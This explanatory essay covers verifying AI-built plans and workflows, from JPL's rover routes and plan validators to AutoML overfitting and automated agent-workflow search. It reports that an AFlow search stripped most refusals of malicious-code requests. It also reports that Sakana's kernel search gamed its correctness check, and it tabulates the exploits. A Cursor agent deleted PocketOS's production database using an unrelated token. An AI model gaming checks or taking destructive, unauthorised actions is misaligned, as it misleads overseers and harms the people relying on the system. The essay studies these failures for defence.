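The rover's actual track on 10 December closely matched the planned one, which had seven waypoints. Two successful drives are very weak statistical evidence, because they rule out only failure rates above 78% with 95% confidence. The drives also tested the whole chain, including the edits, so they can't show how often Claude's unedited routes would be safe. JPL did not need to know that, because it could examine each route before the rover moved.

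NASA seems not to have announced another drive planned this way since. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described the agency as still testing an AI tool for preparing routes. In its October account of the distance record, NASA JPL still described rover planners on Earth as selecting the waypoints. It credited AutoNav with evaluating the terrain for more than 90% of the distance driven, but AutoNav was in use long before Claude. JPL's engineers estimated that Claude would halve route-planning time, but the time saved in routine use depends on how long people spend reviewing each route.

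### Why checking is easier than planning

The general method is to treat the composer as untrusted and run a plan only after a checker has accepted it. DO-330 allows the same arrangement for code generators. The composer can then be a language model that nobody can explain and that its supplier can replace at short notice. A worse model will have more plans rejected, but a bad plan will run only if the checker misses it.

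This works best when checking a plan is much easier than finding one. An agent composing a ten-step plan may have trillions of sequences to choose from, but a checker only has to go through the ten steps it receives. A checker can also be easier to prove correct than a planner. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) lists about 17,500 lines of formal definitions and proof for one verified planner, compared with about 3,000 for a verified checker of classical plans, in which actions follow one another. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) notes that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans, and that at the time nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner.

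If a planner reports that no plan exists, a plan checker has no steps to check, so the planner has to supply a different kind of evidence, called an unsolvability certificate. For problems with timed actions, the formal work behind a checker of these certificates runs to more than 25,000 lines.

### Four actions and one mistake

Planning researchers call such a checker a plan validator. The best known is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which checked several thousand plans in an international planning competition. It reads problems written in PDDL, a standard language in which each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

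The validator begins with the initial state, a list of everything true at the start. It tests the first action's preconditions against that list. If they hold, it removes the facts the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and goes on to the next action. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

Suppose a rover is at A with its arm stowed, and the goal is to collect a sample at B and finish at C. A planner proposes four actions:

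| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result of the test | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from A to B | At A, arm stowed | Both hold | At B, no longer at A |
| 2 | Unfold the arm | Arm stowed | Holds | Arm unfolded, no longer stowed |
| 3 | Drill at B | At B, arm unfolded | Both hold | Sample collected |
| 4 | Drive from B to C | At B, arm stowed | Fails: arm not stowed | Not applied |

All four actions are sensible, and the arm was stowed at the start. The plan fails because step 2 changed a fact that step 4 relies on, which a reviewer who looked at each action separately could easily miss. VAL can also give repair advice, which here would be to make "arm stowed" true before step 4, and folding the arm after drilling does that. The corrected plan has to go through the validator again, since a repair can break something else.

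Conditions that must hold throughout an action are harder to check. Howey and colleagues worked on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery had to stay above a minimum charge while solar panels filled it and instruments drained it. Checking only the start and end of an action can miss a violation in between. In one of their examples, *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 must stay above zero from *t* = 0 to *t* = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. VAL has to find where such curves cross zero, and its developers had to restrict it to formulas it can solve.

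### Bugs in the validator

These checks depend on the validator being correct, and VAL had bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it sometimes confused different facts. If an action required a relation between objects named OA and OB, VAL would accept the same relation between O and AOB, probably because both pairs of names read OAOB when joined. This bug let them construct incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid. VAL also crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried, though a crash is less dangerous than a wrong acceptance. The false acceptances never showed up on the competition problems, so years of use in competitions had not revealed them.

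Abdulaziz and Lammich built what they believe was the first formally verified plan validator. They wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan, then a fast program to check plans. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they proved that the program accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof, and Isabelle does this with a small core. The definition takes about 50 lines, against 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can read it and judge whether it is right. Verification caused little loss of speed. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the approach to timed plans. Its validator was slower than VAL but never took more than a second per plan, and the two gave the same result on every test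 case.

The proofs don't cover the parser, which reads the plan from a file. A parser bug could make the validator approve a slightly different plan from the one that will run. Both teams kept the parser separate and say that users have to trust it.

### What office and software tasks lack

Even a perfect validator can only compare a plan with a model of the world. If the person who wrote the rules for the sampling rover had forgotten that driving requires a stowed arm, the validator would have accepted all four actions. JPL had a detailed replica of one machine, years of experience with it, and terrain that hardly changes between planning and driving. In an office, by contrast, a colleague may edit the order while the checker is still running, the bank's system belongs to somebody else, and no simulation predicts how a customer will react to an e-mail. Software developers can at least try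 a change on a copy of their system, but the copy often lacks the live data and permissions that make a mistake serious.

The method also needs a complete plan before execution begins. JPL had the whole route in advance, and AutoNav could vary it only within the keep-in zones. Many office agents instead choose each step after seeing the result of the last. They could write out the branches beforehand, and automata-based methods can check a workflow with branches, but the agents would lose some of the flexibility that made them attractive.

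A validator that returns a result within a second would delay few office tasks. But the Mars drives also relied on engineers who studied each route, which is impractical for thousands of workflows a day.

The hardest part is probably writing a specification that covers the harm. A rover can tip, slide, spin its wheels or get stuck, and engineers can describe most of these in terms of slopes, positions and ground. Some office harms are just as easy to state: no order gets two refunds, and no payment leaves without an eligibility check. Others are harder to state, such as a reply that misleads the customer or a code change that passes its tests but solves the wrong problem. Howey and colleagues faced this problem in space operations, where some goals were political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change, and no planning language could express them. Their answer was to let people make those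 plans and use VAL to check whether the plans could be carried out. An online shop could divide the work in a similar way, with a program checking the amount and looking for duplicate refunds, and a person deciding whether an unusual complaint deserves a refund.

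## AutoML: pipelines built by search and then frozen

JPL's engineers could test a planned route against a detailed model of the rover, but no such model exists for a program that predicts which refund requests are fraudulent. The program has to be right about future customers, and the only practical way to check it is to score it on past cases. Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses that same score to compose the program. It does this once, in advance, so reviewers can test the finished program for as long as they like. But the search has already used some of the past cases they would want to test it on, so those cases no longer provide independent evidence.

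### What the search puts together

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw data into a prediction. A pipeline for detecting refund fraud might fill in missing customer ages with the average, put order values on a logarithmic scale, and then apply a decision tree. Each step involves choices, such as whether to use the average or the median, and how deep the tree may grow. These choices are hyperparameters, settings that somebody must fix before the learning starts. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, stress that preprocessing choices are hyperparameters too, although users rarely treat them that way. The type of model can also count as one. In one of their examples, just two settings of a single tree algorithm give 2,100 combinations.

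Researchers call the joint problem combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH. Split the data *k* times into a training part *T*ᵢ and a validation part *V*ᵢ. The search then looks for

(*Â*, *λ̂*) = arg min over *A* ∈ 𝒜 and *λ* ∈ Λ(*A*) of (1/*k*) Σᵢ *L*(*A*, *λ*, *T*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ).

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms and Λ(*A*) is the set of settings that apply to algorithm *A*; a linear model, for example, has no tree depth to set. *L* is the error on *V*ᵢ of the model that *A* learns from *T*ᵢ with settings *λ*. If *A* stands for a whole pipeline, *λ* includes the preprocessing choices. The formula minimizes an estimate of the error, because nobody can observe the true error on future cases.

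AutoML tools vary in how much of the pipeline they compose. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) distinguishes tools that fill in a fixed sequence of steps from tools such as TPOT, which also determine the sequence.

Either way, the winner is a frozen workflow, which a team can test and put under version control. Sauer and colleagues describe a finished pipeline as a chain of functions, *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))). The functions contain numbers learned from the training data, such as the average age, so freezing the pipeline means storing those numbers too. If staff recompute the average from next month's customers, they are running a different pipeline from the one they tested. Some users cannot freeze a pipeline themselves. An engineer interviewed for *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) complained that cloud AutoML services did not let users download the model,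 which leaves the supplier to decide what stays frozen.

### One hundred equally good pipelines

Suppose a search tries 100 pipelines, each of which is right about 80% of refund requests in the long run, and scores them all on the same 500 past requests. Luck pushes each score up or down, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the pipelines make independent errors, the best of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

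80% + 2.5 × 1.8% ≈ 84.5%.

The best pipeline scores 84.5% in the search but will be right only 80% of the time, even though every measurement was fair. The best score would be about 82.7% with ten pipelines and just under 86% with a thousand. More data reduces the overestimate, and with 5,000 requests the best of 100 pipelines scores about 81.4%.

The example assumes independent scores, so it shows more inflation than most real searches would. Pipelines trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 2.2 points. Real candidates also differ in quality, and luck matters less when one of them is clearly better.

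Selection also undermines the 3/*n* rule for clean test records. Among 100 workflows that each fail 1% of the time, about five will pass 300 independent tests in a row. A search through all 100 is almost certain to find at least one clean record, so that record no longer justifies 95% confidence that the selected workflow fails less than 1% of the time.

### An untouched test set, or nested resampling

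The simplest remedy is to set aside a test set before the search begins and score only the winning pipeline on it. With 500 fresh requests, the expected score in the example falls back to 80%, give or take about 3.5 points. However, the pipeline can't learn from those 500 cases. Sauer and colleagues recommend a permanent test set only when data are plentiful or when repeating the search would take too much computation. The test set also works only once, because if the team dislikes the score, changes the pipeline and tests again on the same cases, the test set has become part of the search.

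Nested resampling avoids giving up data permanently:

1. Divide the data into, say, ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other nine, with its own internal training and validation splits.
3. Score the winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other parts and average the ten scores.

The team then reruns the search on all the data to get the pipeline it will use. Step 2 has to include the preprocessing. If somebody fills in missing ages using the full data set beforehand, information about the test cases leaks into training. Sauer and colleagues say this mistake is still common despite many warnings.

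The main drawback of nested resampling is the extra computation. Searching 210 combinations with ordinary tenfold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the data in turn for validation, trains 2,100 models plus the final one. Nested resampling with ten outer and two inner parts, the design Sauer and colleagues used, adds 4,210. The result is also harder to interpret, because each outer round may select a different pipeline. It therefore evaluates the composer rather than the frozen workflow, which can be tested on an untouched test set.

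Sauer and colleagues compared these methods on the task of predicting the daily cost of 1,449 periods of palliative care in Germany. They split the data in half 50 times, each time building and scoring models on one half and checking those scores on the other. No model predicted well. The best method's median R², the share of variation a model explains, was 0.074 on the held-out half.

They also imitated a user who tries out preprocessing options by hand and judges them on the training data. One tree algorithm then appeared to reach a median R² of 0.18 or 0.23, depending on the sample size. Comparable Australian and British models, with reported values of 0.17 and 0.27, had generally been accepted as viable, so a nearly useless model could have looked ready for use.

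Ordinary cross-validation did much better. Even after an automated search, its median overstatement of R² was at most 0.018, so nested resampling would have added little here. Sauer and colleagues still advise against relying on ordinary cross-validation after a search, because nobody can know in advance when it is safe. Their splits ignored clusters in the data, so even the scores on "new" data were somewhat too good.

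Automated search has one advantage over a person who adjusts preprocessing by hand, because the search can be rerun inside a nested test. The person often keeps no record of what they tried, so nobody can repeat their process.

### When searching makes the result worse

A search can produce an inflated score without making a bad choice, as with the 100 pipelines above, which were equally good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the more damaging case, in which a search replaces a configuration with a worse one that scores higher.

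At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. To compare tasks, they divide this difference by the largest improvement any incumbent has made over the default configuration or the first one tried.

Say the default is wrong on 20% of cases. The search finds an incumbent that is wrong on 15%, then replaces it with one that has a better validation score but is wrong on 17%. Overtuning is 2 points out of a possible gain of 5, or 0.4 in relative terms. If the search had ended at 21%, the figure would be 6/5, or 1.2. A figure above 1 means the team would have done better to keep the default.

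Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning from the search records of seven published benchmark studies. These studies tried configurations at random or from a fixed grid and measured each one on separate test data. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it exceeded 1, which means the search chose a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

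The 10% figure covers only runs in which some incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, because the ratio becomes unstable below that. About 38.5% of runs fell short of this threshold, so the figure doesn't show how often the search did harm in them. Some "severe" cases may also be trivial in practice. For example, a search that gains 0.2 percentage points and then ends 0.1 below the default has a ratio of 1.5. Rates also varied widely between benchmarks. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

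To find out what makes overtuning likelier, the team analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten yes-or-no prediction tasks. Converted into multipliers, with the other factors held fixed, some of their estimates are:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Fivefold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of a single split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
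| Log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, instead of elastic net, a restrained linear model | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Flexible models are by far the biggest risk factor for overtuning in the table. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, led to overtuning slightly more often than random search did, but the damage was about a quarter smaller. Stopping the search early helped only a little.

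Larger data sets may be fairly safe. Schneider and colleagues cite a study that found little evidence of substantial overfitting on Kaggle, a site where competitors repeatedly score their models on the same public test set. The danger is greatest for an organisation with a few hundred cases and a powerful search tool. An easy precaution is to score the default pipeline on the untouched test set as well. Picking the better of the two pipelines is itself a small search, but it would inflate the score by only about one point in the refund example.

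### How practitioners checked the results

Interviews from 2019 to 2022 show what users did before much of this was measured. The samples were small and the tools have since changed, so the interviews cannot show how common each habit is today.

For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 AutoML users between October 2019 and March 2020. Five built models by hand to compare with the AutoML results. Six went back to manual pipelines for mission-critical projects, where they had to justify each choice. One researcher could inspect everything the search had done but still could not make sense of the design it chose, and he felt he lacked the "hands-on experience to at least put your signature on the models".

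Another user had found that his tool detected leaked answers only when a column's correlation with the answer was about 99.99%. A third restricted the search to elastic net after AutoML had produced a complicated pipeline, and the simpler model performed better. This result fits the later finding about flexible models, though the interview does not establish that overtuning was the cause.

The same interviews also support the case for freezing. Users valued the tools' standard records, which let a successor see what a departed colleague had tried. One platform generated documents for legal compliance.

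Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 users in mid-2022, and three of them validated results by hand. An engineer at a finance company ran the previous model and the AutoML model on the same credit scores and treated a large difference as a warning. This comparison catches large errors, but it also flags real improvements and misses any error that the two models share.

Of the 29 people Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed, only eight actively used AutoML or managed teams that did. They described automation as a way to move human effort from tuning models to verifying them, and several feared that untrained colleagues would automate bad decisions.

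That effort can go to the wrong evidence. Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) found in *Trust in AutoML* that performance metrics were among the most important information for deciding whether to trust an AutoML model. Their participants were students, so the result may not carry over to professionals. But if these metrics come from the search itself, selection inflates them.

### Agents that write pipelines

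A language-model agent can also write a prediction pipeline as ordinary code, score it and revise it. Each revision scored on the same data counts as another try, even though nobody listed the possible combinations in advance. Nested resampling still works in principle, but the team has to rerun the whole agent for each part of the data and clear its notes in between, so that what it learned in one round does not carry over to the next round's test cases. If the data set is public, the model may also have seen the answers during its own training, in which case locking the test set away does not help.

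## Searches that design agent workflows and programs

AutoML searches choose among steps and models that people have listed. A language model can write code, so it can search a far larger space that includes any workflow or program it is able to write. The search usually produces a frozen workflow, which people have time to review. But in 2025, one search that scored workflows only on programming problems removed most of a workflow's refusals of harmful requests. Another filled an archive with "verified" programs, some of which had passed the correctness check when they should not have.

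### Agents written as programs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), divide this kind of search into three parts. The search space is the set of agents the search can express, the search algorithm determines which one to try next, and the evaluation function scores each candidate. Most earlier work searched only over prompts and kept the steps fixed. Hu and colleagues allow any Python program as a candidate, so the search can change the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps together.

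In Meta Agent Search, a language model called the meta agent writes the candidate agents. It gets a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for calling a model, and writes a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. The algorithm keeps an archive of every agent so far with its score. In each round, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, writes the code and reviews it twice to make sure it is new. The program then runs on validation tasks, and if it crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it. The result goes into the archive.

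In one experiment on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the search ran for 25 rounds on 20 validation puzzles. That is a small sample for choosing among so many designs, so Hu and colleagues also scored the agents on 60 puzzles that the search never used.

They argue that searching over code has a safety benefit because people can often read a program, which makes it easier to debug, whereas an agent design stored as a neural network is much harder to interpret. This helps a reviewer, who can see every step, branch and prompt. But in a workflow made of model calls, much of the behaviour depends on how the models respond. A line of code that asks a model for a solution is the same whether the model refuses a harmful request or fulfils it.

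Hu and colleagues also list safety among the things an evaluation function could measure. In their own experiments, the meta agent maximized only performance.

### AFlow's tree search

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents workflows as code but searches more systematically. Each step is a call to a language model, and ordinary code supplies the order, conditions and loops. AFlow fixes the model, its output format and its temperature (a setting for how random its answers are), and searches over the prompts and the code. It also provides ready-made building blocks called operators. "Review and Revise" has a model criticize and correct an answer, and "Ensemble" collects several answers and picks one.

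The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. In a game, each node of the tree is a position. In AFlow each node is a complete workflow, and the nodes below it are edited versions of it. The search starts from an almost empty template and repeats five steps:

1. **Select** a workflow to improve, from the best ones so far and the original template.
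2. **Edit** it. A language model reads the earlier changes to this workflow, whether each one helped, and logs of its wrong answers, then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
3. **Run** the new workflow five times on the validation problems.
4. **Score** it by the average result.
5. **Record** the score, the change and whether it beat the workflow it came from, so that later edits can use this experience.

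The selection step balances good scores against variety. With *n* workflows to choose from, the chance of selecting workflow *i* with score *s*ᵢ is

*P*(*i*) = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*) · exp(*α*(*s*ᵢ − *s*max)) / Σⱼ exp(*α*(*s*ⱼ − *s*max)),

where *λ* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.4. Suppose three workflows score 90, 88 and 80 percent, and the formula counts scores in percentage points. They then have chances of about 61%, 31% and 8%. Even a poor workflow always keeps a chance of *λ*/*n*, so the search can return to it when the leading design stops improving.

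AFlow's search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores level off. It uses a fifth of the data for the search and keeps the rest for testing. On the test part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 87.0% by itself and 94.7% with the best workflow. On some tasks, a smaller model with an AFlow workflow beat GPT-4o at less than 5% of the cost, so companies have a good reason to use such searches.

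Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on school-level maths problems without any operators. The search still built something like an ensemble, apparently because combining several answers raises the score.

### Fewer refusals after twenty rounds

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this kind of search affects safety. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, starting from a workflow with one step that generates an answer. They then tested the first and the best workflow on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs of eight types.

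Accuracy on the programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The results on the malicious requests, with counts worked out from the published percentages, were:

| Workflow | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, before the search | 58 (36.3%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Best workflow after 20 rounds | 9 (5.6%) | 133 (83.1%) |
| The same, with a safety instruction added later | 21 (13.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |

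The accuracy gain may be somewhat inflated, because the search used those same problems to choose the workflow. The search didn't use RedCode-Gen, so the safety results don't have this weakness.

Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. The model writes three independent solutions, and an ensemble step picks one. Shao and colleagues attribute the harm to how this step chooses. In their example, a request for a program that sends spam from hijacked computers produced three solutions. Two only printed a message about contacting the attacker's control server, while the third connected to it and waited for commands. The ensemble step was supposed to pick the most consistent solution, but it picked the third on the grounds that this solution followed the requested steps most fully.

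This explains how the output could become more harmful, but it doesn't explain the missing refusals, because all three solutions in the example complied.

### Can three attempts account for the drop?

A rough calculation, which Shao and colleagues did not make, points to a simpler mechanism. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step picks a real solution whenever it has one. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts refuse:

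0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

That would be about 8 refusals out of 160, and the experiment found 9. So asking three times and preferring an answer to a refusal can cause a large drop in refusals, even with the same model and no harmful intent anywhere in the workflow.

The close match is probably partly a coincidence. The calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to be refused, but a model usually refuses some requests almost every time and others almost never. Any variation between requests raises the expected figure above 4.8%. For example, if the model always refused 58 of the requests and never refused the other 102, asking three times would change nothing. Shao and colleagues also set the temperature to only 0.1, which makes repeated answers more alike.

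The search can also change the wording of the prompts, which may have lowered the refusal rate per attempt. Refusals seem sensitive to the set-up. In a separate comparison with the same model and test set, Shao and colleagues measured a starting refusal rate of 46.3%, ten points higher.

Shao and colleagues added an instruction to the ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions, but refusals rose only to 13.1%. If the three attempts were independent, about 74% of requests would have produced at least one refusal for the step to choose. Either the step mostly failed to follow the instruction, or it rarely had a refusal to choose. Logging the three attempts separately would show which explanation is right, and running the new prompts without the ensemble would show how much the wording contributed.

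The experiment covers one search with one fairly permissive model. Repeated attempts should reduce refusals less in a model that refuses reliably. If such a model refuses each of three attempts 99.4% of the time, it refuses all three at least 98% of the time. But other changes can still sharply lower a high refusal rate. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of the same requests at first, but only 54.4% after Shao and colleagues gave it strategies it had distilled from earlier software tasks.

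### Putting safety into the score

One response is to make the search measure safety as well. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robustness, meaning how well a group of cooperating agents withstands attacks and its own internal failures. Its search rewards each design for correct answers and for both kinds of robustness, and subtracts a penalty for cost. Each problem that a monitor flags in the log lowers the reward. In tests against 11 other methods on four data sets, AutoRAS performed best and lost the least performance under attack.

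That is better than ignoring the property, but the monitor relies partly on a language model to find failures, and the search now optimizes for the monitor's verdict. A design can score higher by failing less often or by failing in ways the monitor misses. Developers who used the same monitor for the final safety test could not tell which had happened.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into this problem with correctness and speed in February 2025. Its system wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), using CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Developers usually rely on the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Faster kernels save time and electricity every time a model runs, but few engineers can write them.

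*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used language models to translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel, then ran an evolutionary search for faster versions. In each round the models received up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones. An evaluation program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured the kernel's running time.

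Sakana reported that 186 of 250 operations from KernelBench, a public benchmark, ran at least as fast as in PyTorch, with a median speedup among those of 1.52 times. Lange and colleagues listed on the project's web page a 381-fold speedup for one operation. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels as a verified data set.

Outsiders ran the kernels and could not reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that the search had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A later version of Sakana's paper credits the user, @main_horse, with helping to test the kernels.

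The exploit was probably one that Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes, in which a kernel does no work. The evaluation program runs PyTorch first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. It then reads the kernel's output from the same place, finds the right answer there, and marks the kernel correct. Because a kernel that does nothing is extremely fast, once one passes, it ranks as the fastest correct example, and the models may build on it in the next round.

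Sakana had some warning. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had already thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had apologized and tightened its evaluation. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results.

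Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a new run with an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with loopholes reduced the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways.

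### Ways to fake a fast kernel

The Stanford lab, which maintains KernelBench, lists four common exploits. The last column of this table adds a possible countermeasure for each:

| Exploit | Why the score looks good | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls PyTorch or another library and contains no new kernel | The library gives the right answer | A search of the code for library calls |
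| The program contains a new kernel but never runs it | A simpler version or a library does the work | A record of which kernels ran |
| The kernel does nothing | The right answer is already in memory | Running the kernel before PyTorch, or overwriting the memory first |
| The kernel works in one GPU queue while the clock times another | The clock stops before the work is done | Waiting for all queues to finish |

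Some tasks also had flaws that let programs get large speedups without cheating. One task was to average the output of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average is always 1/*n*, so a program can return that constant without reading the input. Such a program is very fast and correct for every input, but the speedup is useless for real calculations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, filtered out 43 tasks for this and similar reasons.

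The lab recommends comparing every result with the physical limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can happen during the computation. If a kernel's measured time is below 0.138 milliseconds, either the kernel has not done all the work or the clock is wrong.

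This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the evaluation code, but it catches only large exaggerations. If a kernel actually takes 0.35 milliseconds, a false reading of half that time is still above the limit, so the test misses it.

General coding agents can also produce such tricks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a model settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, reports explicit cases from Codex and Claude Code.

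### Testing for lost properties and for faked ones

AFlow's workflow lost its refusals because nothing in the search measured them. To catch such a loss, people have to list the properties a workflow must keep and test them before and after the search. These tests have to cover the whole workflow, because AFlow never changed Qwen's parameters and a safety test of the model alone would have given the same result both times.

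The size of the test set also limits which changes it can detect. With 160 requests, a drop from 58 refusals to 9 is clear, but a fall of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance.

The list of properties is harder to write than the tests. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to make two folders identical, as the user wanted. It then reused the tool to update a single settings file in a live system, where the tool would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. A refusal test would not reveal this, because the request was harmless. Across eight models and 25 similar pairs of tasks, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong in a way that created a security risk.

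Sakana's search measured the properties it needed, but some kernels scored well without having them. More test cases would not have been enough, because a kernel that leaves PyTorch's answer in place passes on any input when the same evaluation program checks it. Catching this fault requires a second evaluation program with its own memory handling and its own clock, preferably written by other people. The search must never have access to the second program's results, as with an untouched test set in AutoML.

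*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from 2026, uses this separation to study the problem. Its agents improve code using an easy-to-compute substitute score, and the researchers also test the code on real tasks hidden from the agents. If the substitute score rises while the result on the real tasks stays flat or falls, the agent has learned to game the score. The study covers thousands of runs on GPU kernels and algorithms, with three frontier models and five agent configurations.

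Users of Sakana's archive still need to check its kernels themselves. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem. If a review found that the kernel gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. Reviewing the fastest kernels first is sensible because the most suspicious ones are often at the top of the ranking.

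The Stanford lab likewise advises people to inspect high-scoring programs by hand, even after every automatic check, because new exploits keep appearing and are often harder to detect. For kernels, this supports the ADAS argument for readable code, because outsiders exposed the flaw within days after Sakana published its programs. But a reader of AFlow's workflow would have found only three attempts and a choice between them.

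## Agents that deleted live data, 2025 and 2026

AFlow and Sakana's search produced programs that people could read before using them. A coding agent chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, so people can't read the full sequence of commands in advance. If the agent can reach a live system, a bad command may do damage before anyone sees it. PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, lost its database this way on 24 April 2026.

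### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a database's storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

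Deleting a volume requires an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account without a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could do anything else.

The agent then composed a single command and sent it to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The command contained the token, the volume's ID and the name of an operation, volumeDelete. The API did not require confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live production database that customers depended on and the backups in PocketOS's account were gone. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

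On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered it by 27 April, when Crane posted the news.

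In a narrow sense, every component except the agent worked as designed. The token was valid, the request was well formed, and the API handled it as it would a request from any deployment script.

### Where the accounts differ

Later retellings got some of this wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, which would make Amazon the host. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, rules this out. Abdelwahab and Crane both describe a Railway token and print the same command.

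Crane wrote that every Railway token gives unlimited access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, and says that a project token can also be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

Crane was wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but he was partly right, because Abdelwahab doesn't describe any token limited to a single operation, apart from a log-in scheme for third-party apps. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

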